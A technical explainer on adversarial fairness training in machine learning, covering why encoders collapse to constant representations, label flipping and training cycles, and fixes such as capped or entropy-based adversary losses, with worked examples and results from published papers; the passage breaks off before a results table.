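# Collapse to trivial representations in adversarial fairness training, and how to prevent it

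## What is adversarial fairness training, and what does it mean for it to collapse?

Adversarial fairness training aims to make a machine-learning model's decisions, or the features behind them, independent of a protected attribute, such as gender or race, that should not influence the outcome. Leaving the attribute out of the input is usually not enough, because other inputs correlate with it. The method adds a second neural network, the adversary, which learns to predict the protected attribute from the model's decisions or features, while the model learns to make that prediction fail.

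Collapse happens when the model makes the adversary fail by computing the same representation for every input. The adversary then can't learn anything about an input from its representation, but the representation is also useless for other tasks.

The encoder, the most important part of the model here, turns an input X (a row of census data, a photograph) into a list of numbers called the representation, or embedding, R, which later tasks use in place of the raw input. The adversary takes R and outputs a probability for each value of the protected attribute S. Most designs also have a target predictor, which takes the same R and predicts the desired label Y. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) instead attaches the adversary to the model's final output, so the adversary receives the prediction rather than R.

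### Entropy, cross-entropy, mutual information, parity

The entropy of S measures how uncertain S is before anyone has looked at the input:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s)$$

For a binary attribute split evenly, this is ln 2, or 0.693.

The adversary's loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the adversary gave to the true value of S, averaged over the examples. A probability of 0.9 on the true value gives a loss of 0.105. If S is binary and balanced, an adversary that answers 0.5 every time has a loss of 0.693, which is also the entropy of S. This is the baseline for guessing when reading training curves.

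Mutual information is the amount by which R reduces the uncertainty about S:

$$I(R;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid R)$$

The last term, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. It is also the lowest cross-entropy any adversary can reach. An adversary reaches it by outputting the true conditional probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues base their fairness proofs on this fact. If such an adversary is always 90% sure and is right nine times in ten, its loss is 0.325, so R carries 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 of information about S. A real adversary has a higher loss than the best possible one, so the same subtraction understates the information R carries.

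Those three quantities describe representations and predictions of S. Statistical parity (some authors write "demographic parity") describes decisions. A classifier satisfies it when it gives the positive answer equally often in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0)$$

A common test case is the Adult dataset, a set of census records from which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, trained an ordinary classifier on it, with no adversary, and it missed parity by 0.191: the shares of men and women it labelled as high earners lay 19.1 percentage points apart. Most of that comes from the data, where 30.6% of the men and about 11% of the women earn that much. (The paper prints 16.5% for women, but this doesn't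 fit its own statements that men are 67% of the dataset and women 15% of the high earners. Those imply 11%.)

If R is independent of S, every decision that depends only on R satisfies parity, whoever builds the classifier and whatever it predicts. This is the advantage of removing information about S from the representation instead of correcting a single classifier.

### One round of training

The encoder has parameters θ, and the adversary has parameters φ. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's cross-entropy. $L_{\text{keep}}$ is a retention loss, meaning any loss that increases as R becomes less useful, and is usually the target predictor's error. Each round goes as follows.

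The encoder computes R for a batch of examples, the adversary predicts S from each R, and the training program works out $L_{\text{adv}}$. With the encoder held fixed, the adversary takes a small step that lowers its loss:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \phi}$$

where η is the step size. The adversary is now a slightly better detector. Next, the adversary stays fixed and the encoder moves:

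$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{keep}}}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

Because of the minus sign in front of α, the step pushes $L_{\text{adv}}$ up while it pushes $L_{\text{keep}}$ down. The gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ reaches the encoder through the frozen adversary, so it shows which way to change each number in R to make this particular adversary do worse. Then the round starts again. When λ = 0, the update has no term that favors a useful R.

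In theory, the adversary should be trained to its optimum before each encoder step. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, call that unrealistic and instead alternate single steps of each. (Their printed pseudocode swaps θ and φ on the left-hand side of the two update lines.) They say the two are hard to keep in balance, because an adversary that is too good gives the encoder weak gradients and one that is too poor gives it uninformative ones. They found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the encoder when that accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60%.

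The alternative is to do both updates in a single pass with a gradient reversal layer between R and the adversary. The layer copies R unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by a negative number, −α, in the backward pass. An ordinary optimiser minimising all the losses will then improve the adversary while, because of the flipped sign, updating the encoder to increase the adversary's loss. Beutel and colleagues trained their fair classifiers this way.

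### Where the method comes from, and a recent use

The idea is older than the fairness literature. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992), the journal version of a 1991 report, did not involve a protected attribute. Each unit of a representation had a predictor that learned to predict the unit's value from the other units, while the unit learned to be unpredictable. Schmidhuber hoped the units would encode independent facts about the input. He ran the two opposed updates either in alternating passes or in one pass, by flipping signs.

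In that paper, Schmidhuber observes that surplus units can satisfy independence by emitting the same value for every input, and he discusses extra terms that reward variance and accurate reconstruction of the input. In the version he preferred, the units maximise the same error that the predictors minimise, so a constant unit gets the worst possible score because it is perfectly predictable. Fairness training loses this protection because the adversary predicts S, which the encoder cannot change. Making R constant removes the adversary's evidence about S without reducing the uncertainty in S itself.

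Domain adaptation came next, when *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) developed the approach in full in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Here S records which of two datasets an input came from, such as labelled synthetic images or unlabelled real ones. If the features do not reveal the dataset, a classifier trained on the labelled images is more likely to work on the unlabelled ones. A label predictor trains on the same features throughout, so the design included a retention loss from the start.

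Edwards and Storkey credit that work as their inspiration and replace the dataset marker with gender or race. Their model has an encoder, an adversary, a target predictor and a decoder, which reconstructs X from R. They state that the adversarial objective alone has a trivial solution, a constant R, and that learning anything interesting requires added constraints.

Adversarial fairness training is still in use. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) applies it to individualized treatment rules, which are models that choose one of several options, medical or commercial, for each person. The adversary is a linear classifier that takes the network's last hidden layer, of 32 or 64 units, as input. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the adversary. A loss on treatment outcomes trains the network to retain useful information. Because adversarial training is unstable, the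 objective also penalizes covariance between the network's output and the sensitive attribute S.

One test of FairITR uses data on 64,000 customers of a retailer, each given one of three marketing treatments. The protected attribute is whether the customer bought women's merchandise in the previous year, and unfairness is measured from 0 (both groups get each treatment equally often) to 1. A conventional method scored 0.498. Hiding the attribute from that method lowered the score only to 0.478, while FairITR scored 0.048. The estimated share of customers who would visit the website changed only from 18.4% to 18.3%. An older two-stage method, which also trains its representation adversarially, was slightly fairer on this test (0.031), but FairITR beat it on two medical datasets.

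Giving the adversary more weight can make a model less fair. Chen and colleagues got the fairest results on the marketing data with a weight of 0.05. Above that, unfairness generally rose again and outcomes tended to get worse, which they tentatively attributed to unstable training.

### How CLIP works

Some of the clearest evidence on collapse comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

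CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector in the same space. The model scales both vectors to length 1. The similarity score is their dot product, which at that length equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The encoders were trained with a contrastive loss, which uses all N × N scores between the images and texts in a batch of N matching pairs. The loss multiplies each image's N scores by a learned factor, turns them into probabilities over the N texts, and takes the cross-entropy against the matching text. It does the same for each text over the N images, then averages the two. Lowering this loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes the N² − N wrong pairings apart. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768. If every score in such a batch were equal,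 each candidate would get probability 1/N and the loss would be ln N, about 10.4, so the encoders can get below that only by giving different inputs different vectors.

After this training, CLIP can classify images into categories without being given labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. You write a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", encode the sentences, and pick the one with the highest score for the image. The overview *Generative Models* (2026) describes the text vectors as fixed classification weights. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way, choosing among 1,000 categories without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million training examples.

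*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) uses face photographs with gender labels and a set of queries, such as "A photo of a smart person", to debias CLIP. An adversary predicts gender from a photograph's similarity scores on those queries, without access to the photograph or its vector.

### Degrees of collapse

Total collapse means that R is the same vector for every input. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in self-supervised learning, where models learn from unlabelled images, and calls it complete collapse.

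When CLIP collapses, it can give every image-query pair the same score, and Berg and colleagues warn that unrestrained adversarial training can cause this. Search results then come back in arbitrary order, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet would be about 0.1%. Even so, the image embeddings could still differ in directions orthogonal to every query vector, in which case they would keep some information that no text query can reach.

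A classifier can collapse too, by giving everyone the same answer. This is easy to miss. Only about 24% of the people in the Adult dataset earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that always answers "no" satisfies parity exactly and is right about 76% of the time, against 82% for the ordinary classifier that Beutel and colleagues trained. Random answers are no more informative. *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (2019) argues that when the label and the protected attribute are highly correlated, a classifier can reach parity only by answering at random, and its model has an extra noise input for that purpose. As the researchers made the dataset harder in this respect, the weight on that last input grew. ("Only" is too strong, since a constant answer would do as well.)

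In partial collapse, R still varies but has lost useful features. The embeddings may fill fewer dimensions than are available. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* found this even in a model with a contrastive loss, where the embeddings did not vary along several of their 128 dimensions. Checking that each number in R varies will not always catch partial collapse, because the numbers can all vary a lot and still duplicate one another, as *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) points out.

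Fairness training can do this kind of damage without making the model useless. In one of the runs by Berg and colleagues that used only the adversary's loss, the share of captions for which CLIP ranked the right photograph in its top five results fell from 85.9% to 64.2%. What counts as collapse is partly a matter of judgement. If Y depends on S, as income does in the Adult data, then removing S has to reduce accuracy somewhat, and it seems wrong to call that part of the drop collapse.

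Label flipping is a different failure. The encoder makes the adversary predict the wrong attribute value with high confidence, so R still encodes the attribute, but in reversed form.

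## Why is a constant representation a perfect answer to the adversary?

If R is the same vector for every person, the adversary can predict the protected attribute only from the overall proportions of the groups. No representation can make a fully trained adversary perform worse than that, so a constant R gets the best possible score on the adversarial objective. A representation that hides the protected attribute and keeps everything else gets the same score.

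### The ceiling on the adversary's loss

A short derivation shows why H(S|R) is the lowest loss any adversary can reach. Hold the encoder fixed. Let p(s|r) be the true probability of each attribute value given the representation, and q(s|r) the probability that the adversary outputs. The adversary's average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(S\mid R)] = H(S\mid R) + \mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid R)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid R)\big)\big]$$

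The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Training the adversary can remove this part, but it does not change H(S|R). *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proves the same result for its version of the game.

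Now let the encoder change too. It raises this minimum as far as it can:

$$\max_\theta\, H(S\mid R) = \max_\theta\,\big[H(S) - I(R;S)\big]$$

The encoder cannot change H(S). Mutual information is never negative and is zero exactly when R and S are independent. The best adversary's loss is therefore at most H(S), and it equals H(S) exactly when R and S are independent.

A constant is independent of everything, so if R never varies, p(s|r) equals p(s) and the loss is H(S). Edwards and Storkey point out this trivial solution, without proof, directly below their minimax problem.

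The ceiling on the loss applies only to the best adversary, and a half-trained one can exceed it. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests that this gap between the real adversary and the best one causes some of the errors of adversarial methods, and that training the adversary more might help.

Raising H(S|R) does improve fairness. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves that a high value limits the parity gap of every decision made from R. But a loss very close to the ceiling can still leave a large gap. Suppose R is a single yes-or-no value, "yes" for 57% of men and 43% of women, in a population with equal numbers of each. The best adversary's loss is 0.683, only 0.01 below the ceiling, yet a decision that follows R has a parity gap of 14 percentage points. Designers therefore have a reason to weight the adversarial term heavily.

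### Two independent facts

Take a population in which gender and skill are independent, each split evenly, and let the input state both. Gender is the protected attribute.

| R | Best adversary's loss | Remaining uncertainty about skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and skill | 0 | 0 |
| Skill | 0.693 | 0 |
| Skill, with a random 10% of values wrong | 0.693 | 0.325 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The adversarial objective scores the first row worse than the other three, which it scores equally. Adding noise to the skill value moves R gradually from the second row to the last, and the best adversary's loss stays at 0.693 throughout. The objective therefore neither penalizes collapse nor favors it, so which representation the encoder learns depends on how training runs.

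*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if the input X determines S and takes finitely many values, an R that is independent of S can carry up to H(X|S) of information about X. Here that limit is 0.693, and R = skill reaches it. So does an R that records only whether a person is "a skilled man or an unskilled woman". This second R is also independent of gender, but on its own it reveals nothing about skill, so reaching the limit does not guarantee that R keeps the useful information.

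Whether skill ties with a constant also depends on the population. Suppose every man who applies for some job is skilled and every woman is not. Then R = skill gives gender away completely. *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations* (Lechner and Ben-David, 2022) proves that for any representation that varies at all, there is a population in which a classifier built on it misses parity by more than 0.9. If R varies, some member of one group has a different R from some member of the other, and in a population concentrated on those two people, a classifier that separates them is as unfair as possible. Only a constant R guarantees parity in every population, so requiring that guarantee forces collapse.

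### The constant predictor in a fairness proof

Zhang and colleagues put the constant to work in their Proposition 1, which concerns an adversary that reads the model's prediction instead of R. Write W for the predictor's weights, U for the adversary's weights and L(W, U) for the adversary's loss. The proposition assumes that:

- L is convex in U, concave in W and continuously differentiable.
- Some weights W₀ make the predictor give the same output for every input. All zeros would do.
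- Some adversary weights U₀ give the same loss whatever W is, namely the lowest loss possible against the constant predictor. In effect, this adversary ignores the prediction.
- Both networks converge, to W* and U*.

The conclusion is that L(W*, U*) = L(W*, U₀), meaning that the adversary gains nothing from seeing the prediction. The proof is a chain that ends where it began:

$$L(W^*,U_0)\ \ge\ L(W^*,U^*)\ \ge\ L(W_0,U^*)\ \ge\ L(W_0,U_0)\ =\ L(W^*,U_0)$$

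The first step holds because the adversary has converged, so switching to U₀ cannot lower its loss. The second holds because the predictor has also converged, and it would still be moving towards the constant predictor if that gave the adversary a higher loss. The third holds because U₀ is the best adversary against a constant, and the last is the assumption about U₀.

The argument depends on its second step, that a converged predictor must defeat the adversary at least as well as a constant does. This allows W* to equal W₀. Zhang and colleagues say that the predictor should still do well at its task because training also lowers its prediction loss, but the proposition doesn't cover task performance. They acknowledge in a footnote that most uses of neural networks violate the assumptions about L.

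Convergence is also a strong assumption. Their update for the predictor takes the gradient of the prediction loss, removes the component along the gradient of the adversary's loss, and adds a term that increases the adversary's loss. The two remaining pieces are perpendicular, so they cancel only if both are zero. A converged predictor must therefore also be at a stationary point of its ordinary prediction loss. If that loss is convex and its minimum is unfair, a capable adversary will always find something to exploit there, and the two networks never converge together.

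### Adding a target loss

If a target predictor also trains on R, and both it and the adversary are as good as possible, the encoder minimises

$$H(Y\mid R) - \alpha\,H(S\mid R)$$

which is the objective that Xie and colleagues derive, with a different letter for the weight. In the example above, let Y be skill. R = skill scores −0.693α and a constant scores 0.693 − 0.693α, so the constant loses by 0.693 at every α. Xie and colleagues call this a "win-win" equilibrium. When Y and S are correlated they speak of a "competing" one, in which the weight settles the balance.

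That balance can be all or nothing. (The calculations in the rest of this passage are worked examples, not published results, except where a paper is named.) Suppose first that Y equals S. The two entropies are then the same quantity, and the objective becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(S\mid R)$$

The optimal R reveals Y fully when α < 1 and reveals nothing about Y when α > 1. When α = 1, every representation scores zero. No value of α makes a partly informative R the unique best choice.

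Now let Y and S each be split evenly and agree for 80% of people, and let the input carry nothing beyond Y. Revealing Y leaves an uncertainty about S of 0.500, so Y carries 0.193 of information about S. R = Y scores −0.500α, while a constant scores 0.693 − 0.693α. The constant wins once

$$\alpha > \frac{H(Y)}{I(S;Y)} = \frac{0.693}{0.193} \approx 3.60$$

Whether a noisy version of Y can beat both depends on whether the label is balanced. In *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015) study how much someone can publish about one variable without exposing another. They prove that, for a balanced binary variable with symmetric noise, each unit of information leaked about S yields at most H(Y)/I(S;Y) units about Y, which is again 3.60. It is therefore best to leak everything below the threshold and nothing above it. The switch is less sharp when the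 label is unbalanced, because the first small amount of leakage yields more than the average, so some partly informative R still beats a constant a little above H(Y)/I(S;Y).

The constant is the best representation in this example because the only input is the binary variable Y. R takes any value r with probability 0.8·p(r|Y=1) + 0.2·p(r|Y=0) in one group and 0.2·p(r|Y=1) + 0.8·p(r|Y=0) in the other. These are equal only if p(r|Y=1) = p(r|Y=0), which means that R carries no information about Y. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015) prove this for every pair of dependent binary variables in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, and note that it can fail once the observed variable has a third value.

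Giving the encoder S as an extra input is enough to change the outcome. Call the groups A, where 80% have Y = 1, and B, where 20% do. The encoder can sort people into three classes:

- "Yes" contains a random quarter of the Y = 1 people in A and all the Y = 1 people in B.
- "No" contains all the Y = 0 people in A and a random quarter of the Y = 0 people in B.
- "Unclear" contains everyone else.

Each group then has 20% "yes", 20% "no" and 60% "unclear", so knowing a person's class doesn't help predict their group. The class still determines Y for the 40% of people in the "yes" and "no" classes.

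| R | H(Y\|R) | H(S\|R) | Score at α = 1 | Score at α = 3 | Score at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −1.501 | −2.502 |
| Three classes | 0.416 | 0.693 | −0.277 | −1.664 | −3.050 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | −1.386 | −2.773 |

The three classes score 0.277 lower than the constant at every α, and lower is better, so a constant is never the best answer with this richer input. If training still produces a constant, the cause is the optimisation or a missing target loss, not the data.

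### What parity costs in any case

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the shares of people with Y = 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that any classifier that satisfies parity obeys

$$\text{Err}_A + \text{Err}_B \ \ge\ \big|P(Y=1\mid A) - P(Y=1\mid B)\big|$$

where each Err is the share of that group the classifier gets wrong. The proof is short. A classifier that says "yes" to a share c of a group whose base rate is b must make mistakes on at least |c − b| of that group. Parity forces the same c on both groups, and the distances from c to the two base rates add up to at least the distance between them. It follows that at least one group has an error of half the gap or more. If the classifier misses parity by some amount, the bound falls by that amount.

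In the 80% example the base rates are 0.8 and 0.2, so the bound is 0.6. A classifier using the three classes reaches it by answering "yes" for everyone in "yes" and "unclear", with errors of 0 in A and 0.6 in B. A constant answer has a summed error of 1.0. Parity makes 0.6 of that unavoidable, and the other 0.4 comes from collapse, which is avoidable if the encoder can see S. If the encoder sees only Y, every fair classifier has a summed error of 1.0, so the bound may be unreachable with the available input. When Y equals S, the bound itself is 1.0 and a constant answer is as good as any other fair one, as Zhao and Gordon point out.

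They also trained classifiers on the Adult census data with different weights on the adversary. In their version of the data, the base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a gap of 0.197. The bounds and the last row below follow from those rates.

| Classifier | Parity gap | Summed error | Lower bound at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| Adversary weight 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
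| Adversary weight 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 0.423 | 0.197 |

Going from no adversary to a weight of 5 removes most of the parity gap and adds 0.020 to the summed error. Going from 5 to 50 removes another 0.004 of the gap and adds 0.065 to the error, about half of the remaining distance to the useless classifier. Zhao and Gordon read the rising error as confirmation of their theory. The error does move in the direction they predict, but the theorem can't explain the size of the second increase, since the bound rises by only 0.004. Most of that increase looks avoidable, because the printed figures imply that the classifier with weight 50 is wrong about roughly 12.4% of women, slightly worse than always answering "no".

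*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) calls a fair representation "effective" if it leaves out protected information that ordinary training would have encoded, and "harmless" if it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the target. It makes the broader claim that a representation may not be able to be both when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. It gives this conflict as the reason several benchmark studies found no consistent advantage for fair representations over ordinary training. The gender-and-skill example fits this claim, because an ideal representation for predicting skill alone would already leave out gender, so an adversary would have nothing to remove.

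### Choosing α

The adversary's loss alone is not enough to set α, because it is the same for a useful R and an uninformative one. In *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) choose α by cross-fitting. They divide the labelled data into parts, train on some, predict the rest, and compare accuracy and bias across values of α.

Their subject is satellite measurement, not discrimination. Researchers who study how roads affect forests often use a model's estimates of forest cover, and if those estimates are too low near roads, the study will find deforestation that never happened. The simplest adversary in the paper is a linear regression of the model's errors on the road variable, and its loss is the mean square of whatever the regression leaves unexplained. If the main loss is also mean squared error, the combined objective works out as

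$$(\text{squared error that roads explain}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\text{squared error that roads do not explain})$$

As in the case where Y equals S, the objective's behavior changes at α = 1. At that value, error unrelated to roads has no effect on the objective. Above it, increasing such error improves the objective without limit, because this loss has no upper bound such as H(S). Failure here would look like random noise instead of a constant.

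Sanford and colleagues describe the same danger in words. With α too low the bias remains, and with α too high the model may produce inaccurate measurements just to raise the adversary's loss. They add that coin flips would satisfy their constraint and be useless. (That is true only if real forest cover is unrelated to roads, as in their first simulation. Otherwise the errors of a coin flip would follow the roads too.)

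On real data from West Africa, raising α from 0 to 1 quickly eliminated the bias. The squared error rose when the main model was a logistic regression, as expected, but fell with a three-layer neural network. The proposed explanation is that the adversary acted as a regulariser and reduced overfitting. Results varied between runs, and a standard model with no adversary sometimes came closer to the true effect.

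## How does training go wrong, and does a different adversarial loss help?

In practice, the encoder trains against the current adversary, and an imperfect adversary's loss can rise above H(S) without limit. The encoder can therefore gain more from label flipping, which makes the adversary confidently wrong, than from removing the attribute. The adversary soon learns the reversed code, so the flipping can become a cycle. Several researchers have changed the loss or the update rule to prevent this. Most of these changes make training steadier, but under nearly all of them a constant representation still satisfies the adversarial objective.

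### Erasing and flipping

Suppose S is gender, evenly split, and the current adversary gives the true value a probability of 0.9, so its loss is 0.105. If the encoder erases gender from R, that probability falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.693. If the encoder instead swaps the vectors for men and women, the same adversary gives the true value a probability of only 0.1, and its loss rises to 2.303. The encoder gains 0.588 from erasing gender and 2.197 from swapping the vectors, almost four times as much.

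The flipped R still encodes gender, so once the adversary has relearned the code, its loss is back at 0.105.

The gradients also encourage flipping. If the adversary is a logistic classifier that gives the true value probability p, the gradient it sends to R is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 at the start, 0.5 at the point of erasure and 0.9 after a flip, so the gradient keeps growing after R passes the point of erasure, where it should stop. The same formula explains the balance problem that Edwards and Storkey reported. An adversary with p = 0.99 gives a factor of only 0.01, while one that is mostly wrong produces a large gradient in a direction that has little to do with where R encodes the attribute.

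Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, report that when they debiased models such as CLIP by only maximizing the adversary's cross-entropy, its predictions flipped from one label to another instead of becoming less confident. They had trained the adversary beforehand and did not update it during debiasing, so it could not relearn after a flip and the cross-entropy stayed high. To prevent this, they added a penalty on the highest probability the adversary gives to any label. That penalty cannot exceed 1, while the cross-entropy is unbounded, so the gain from a large enough flip would still outweigh it. Another term limits how far the new vectors can move from the originals.

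Some of their results still look like overshooting. For FLAVA, another image-text model, a score measuring how strongly positive captions favored one racial group rose from 0.31 to 0.37, and the favored group changed from Middle Eastern to East Asian. Some of Berg and colleagues' CLIP runs also look like flipping.

### Cycles

A small worked example shows how flipping becomes a cycle. Let R be a single number, w for men and −w for women. The adversary multiplies R by its own weight a and gives the true gender a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−aw)). There is no retention loss. If both players move at the same speed in very small steps, then

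$$\frac{da}{dt} = w(1-p), \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -a(1-p)$$

These two changes cancel in a² + w², which therefore stays constant. The pair (w, a) moves around a circle and never settles at its center. Half a turn looks like this:

| Encoder's w | Adversary's a | Probability of true gender | Adversary's loss | Does R reveal gender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.48 | 1.48 | 0.9 | 0.105 | Yes |
| 0 | 2.10 | 0.5 | 0.693 | No |
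| −1.48 | 1.48 | 0.1 | 2.303 | Yes, reversed |
| −2.10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | Yes, reversed |
| −1.48 | −1.48 | 0.9 | 0.105 | Yes, reversed |

The loss is 0.693 at two points, first when R is empty and again when R reveals gender completely but the adversary is between codes and does not use it. A loss near 0.693 therefore does not prove that gender has been removed from R. If both players update at once with step size η, each step multiplies a² + w² by 1 + η²(1 − p)², so larger steps make the swings grow faster.

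Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, warn of such cycles in an appendix. The encoder may learn to evade the adversary instead of removing information about S. They say cycles can arise whatever the adversary's capacity, even if the adversary is trained to convergence before every encoder step.

The worked example suggests why. The best a is large and positive when w is just above zero, and large and negative when w is just below it. An encoder step that overshoots zero therefore flips the sign of the best a, and the next step overshoots again. But the claim is probably too strong as a general rule. If the two groups' values of R overlap, the best a shrinks smoothly to zero as w does, and small encoder steps can settle.

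Kehrenberg and colleagues' remedy is to train against several adversaries and occasionally restart one at random. This keeps the adversaries at different stages of learning, which makes them harder to flip all at once. For colored digits they used five adversaries, each with a 20% chance of restarting after every pass through the data. For face photographs they used ten, each with a 33% chance. For the Adult data, one adversary was enough.

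*Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) agrees that ensembles worked best among earlier methods, but notes that independently trained attackers could generally still detect the attribute. Its method adds orthogonality constraints to make the adversaries differ. The paper reports leakage close to the lower bound on a sentiment dataset with racial labels.

Protected information can remain in a representation even when the adversary does no better than chance during training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary's accuracy stayed around chance throughout training for every pair of task and attribute, but a classifier trained afterwards still recovered a substantial amount of protected information. Cycling could produce this result, but so could an adversary that was too weak or too slow.

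### What practitioners run into

Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the guide to an open-source implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method, warns of three problems:

- Mode collapse: the predictor gives everyone the same answer.
- Divergence: the parameters run away, perhaps because the learning rate is too high.
- Diminishing gradients: the adversary gets so far ahead that the predictor receives almost no signal.

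The guide calls mode collapse "a real problem" on the Adult data. It recommends low, decaying learning rates, balanced losses, networks with one hidden layer, and frequent checks. Its example code stops training early only if accuracy is above 80%, the parity gap is below 3 percentage points, and between 1% and 99% of people get the positive answer, a condition meant to catch mode collapse.

The guide's own results show how hard this is. With near-default settings, the model labelled 51.5% of men and 2.1% of women as high earners. That 49-point gap is far wider than the 19-point gap for Beutel and colleagues' ordinary classifier, which had no adversary. After tuning, the gap was 12.7 points and the accuracy was 80%, about 4 points better than labelling nobody a high earner.

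### Stopping at a guess

A natural fix is to stop rewarding the encoder once the adversary does no better than guessing. Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, wanted to hide who wrote a digit or whose face was in a picture, while keeping the digit or the facial expression. They began with an objective like that of Ganin and colleagues and found training unstable. They blamed the unlimited cross-entropy, and replaced it so that the encoder minimizes

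$$L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\big|L_{\text{guess}} - L_{\text{adv}}\big|$$

Here $L_{\text{guess}}$ is the cross-entropy of the adversary's predictions against the overall group proportions instead of the true labels. If the adversary ignores R and outputs those proportions, the two losses are equal. If it does worse than guessing, the encoder now has a reason to help it. (A later restatement in the paper has a minus sign before the weight, which would reward the gap. The explanation fits the plus sign.)

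Roy and Boddeti (2019) propose a different change, called MaxEnt-ARL, in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*. The adversary still minimizes cross-entropy, but the encoder now maximizes the entropy of the adversary's predictions. In their motivating example, there are three labels and the first is correct. Predictions of (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the same cross-entropy, but only the second is uninformative. The encoder's new term also needs no protected labels, so it can use data on people whose gender is unknown.

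Applied to the gender example, the losses compare as follows:

| What the encoder optimizes | Gender intact | Gender flipped | Only gender erased | Constant R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (higher is better) | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Feutry and colleagues' gap (lower is better) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | 0 |
| Roy and Boddeti's entropy (higher is better) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

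Both new losses remove the reward for flipping everyone. Neither has different values in the last two columns, because both depend on R only through the adversary's output, which is 0.5 whether R has lost only gender or everything. They therefore cannot penalize the removal of other information from R.

Once the adversary is fully trained, the average entropy of its predictions is H(S|R), which is also its average cross-entropy. The entropy loss therefore leaves the ideal game unchanged, with the same optimal representations, including the constant one. It changes how the encoder behaves only while the adversary is imperfect.

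Roy and Boddeti prove that when the target and the protected attribute are independent, the optimal encoder makes the adversary's output uniform. This can hold only if the groups are the same size. If 67% of people are men, as in the Adult data, a fully trained adversary's predictions must average 67% "man". Their average entropy can then be at most 0.634 nats, compared with 0.693 for a uniform output, and a constant representation R reaches that maximum.

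Feutry and colleagues' gap can also be zero when R still reveals gender. The absolute value comes after averaging over everyone, so the gap is zero if the encoder flips gender for half the people and leaves it intact for the rest. If R also shows which half someone belongs to, a better adversary can still recover gender.

### Results with the capped loss

Training with Feutry and colleagues' loss still collapsed, even with a target loss in the objective. One of their datasets has 55,767 pictures of six cartoon characters with seven facial expressions. As they raised α to 3.5, accuracy at identifying the character fell from 99.97% to 63.63%, while accuracy at identifying the expression fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. At α = 4.5, both accuracies fell to the level of random guessing.

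The update schedule also mattered. On digits written by 30 people, Feutry and colleagues compared updating all the networks at once with alternating between the encoder and the two classifiers, giving each several passes through the data. Over a wide range of α, runs with simultaneous updates ended at random with either light anonymization or strong anonymization and few useful features left. Alternating updates produced results between these two.

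### Results with the entropy loss

Roy and Boddeti tested their loss on five datasets, including the three in the table below. The target is good or bad credit in the German data, income in Adult, and a person's identity in Yale B, a set of face photographs. The protected attribute is gender in the first two and lighting direction in Yale B. The last column is the accuracy of an adversary trained on the finished representation.

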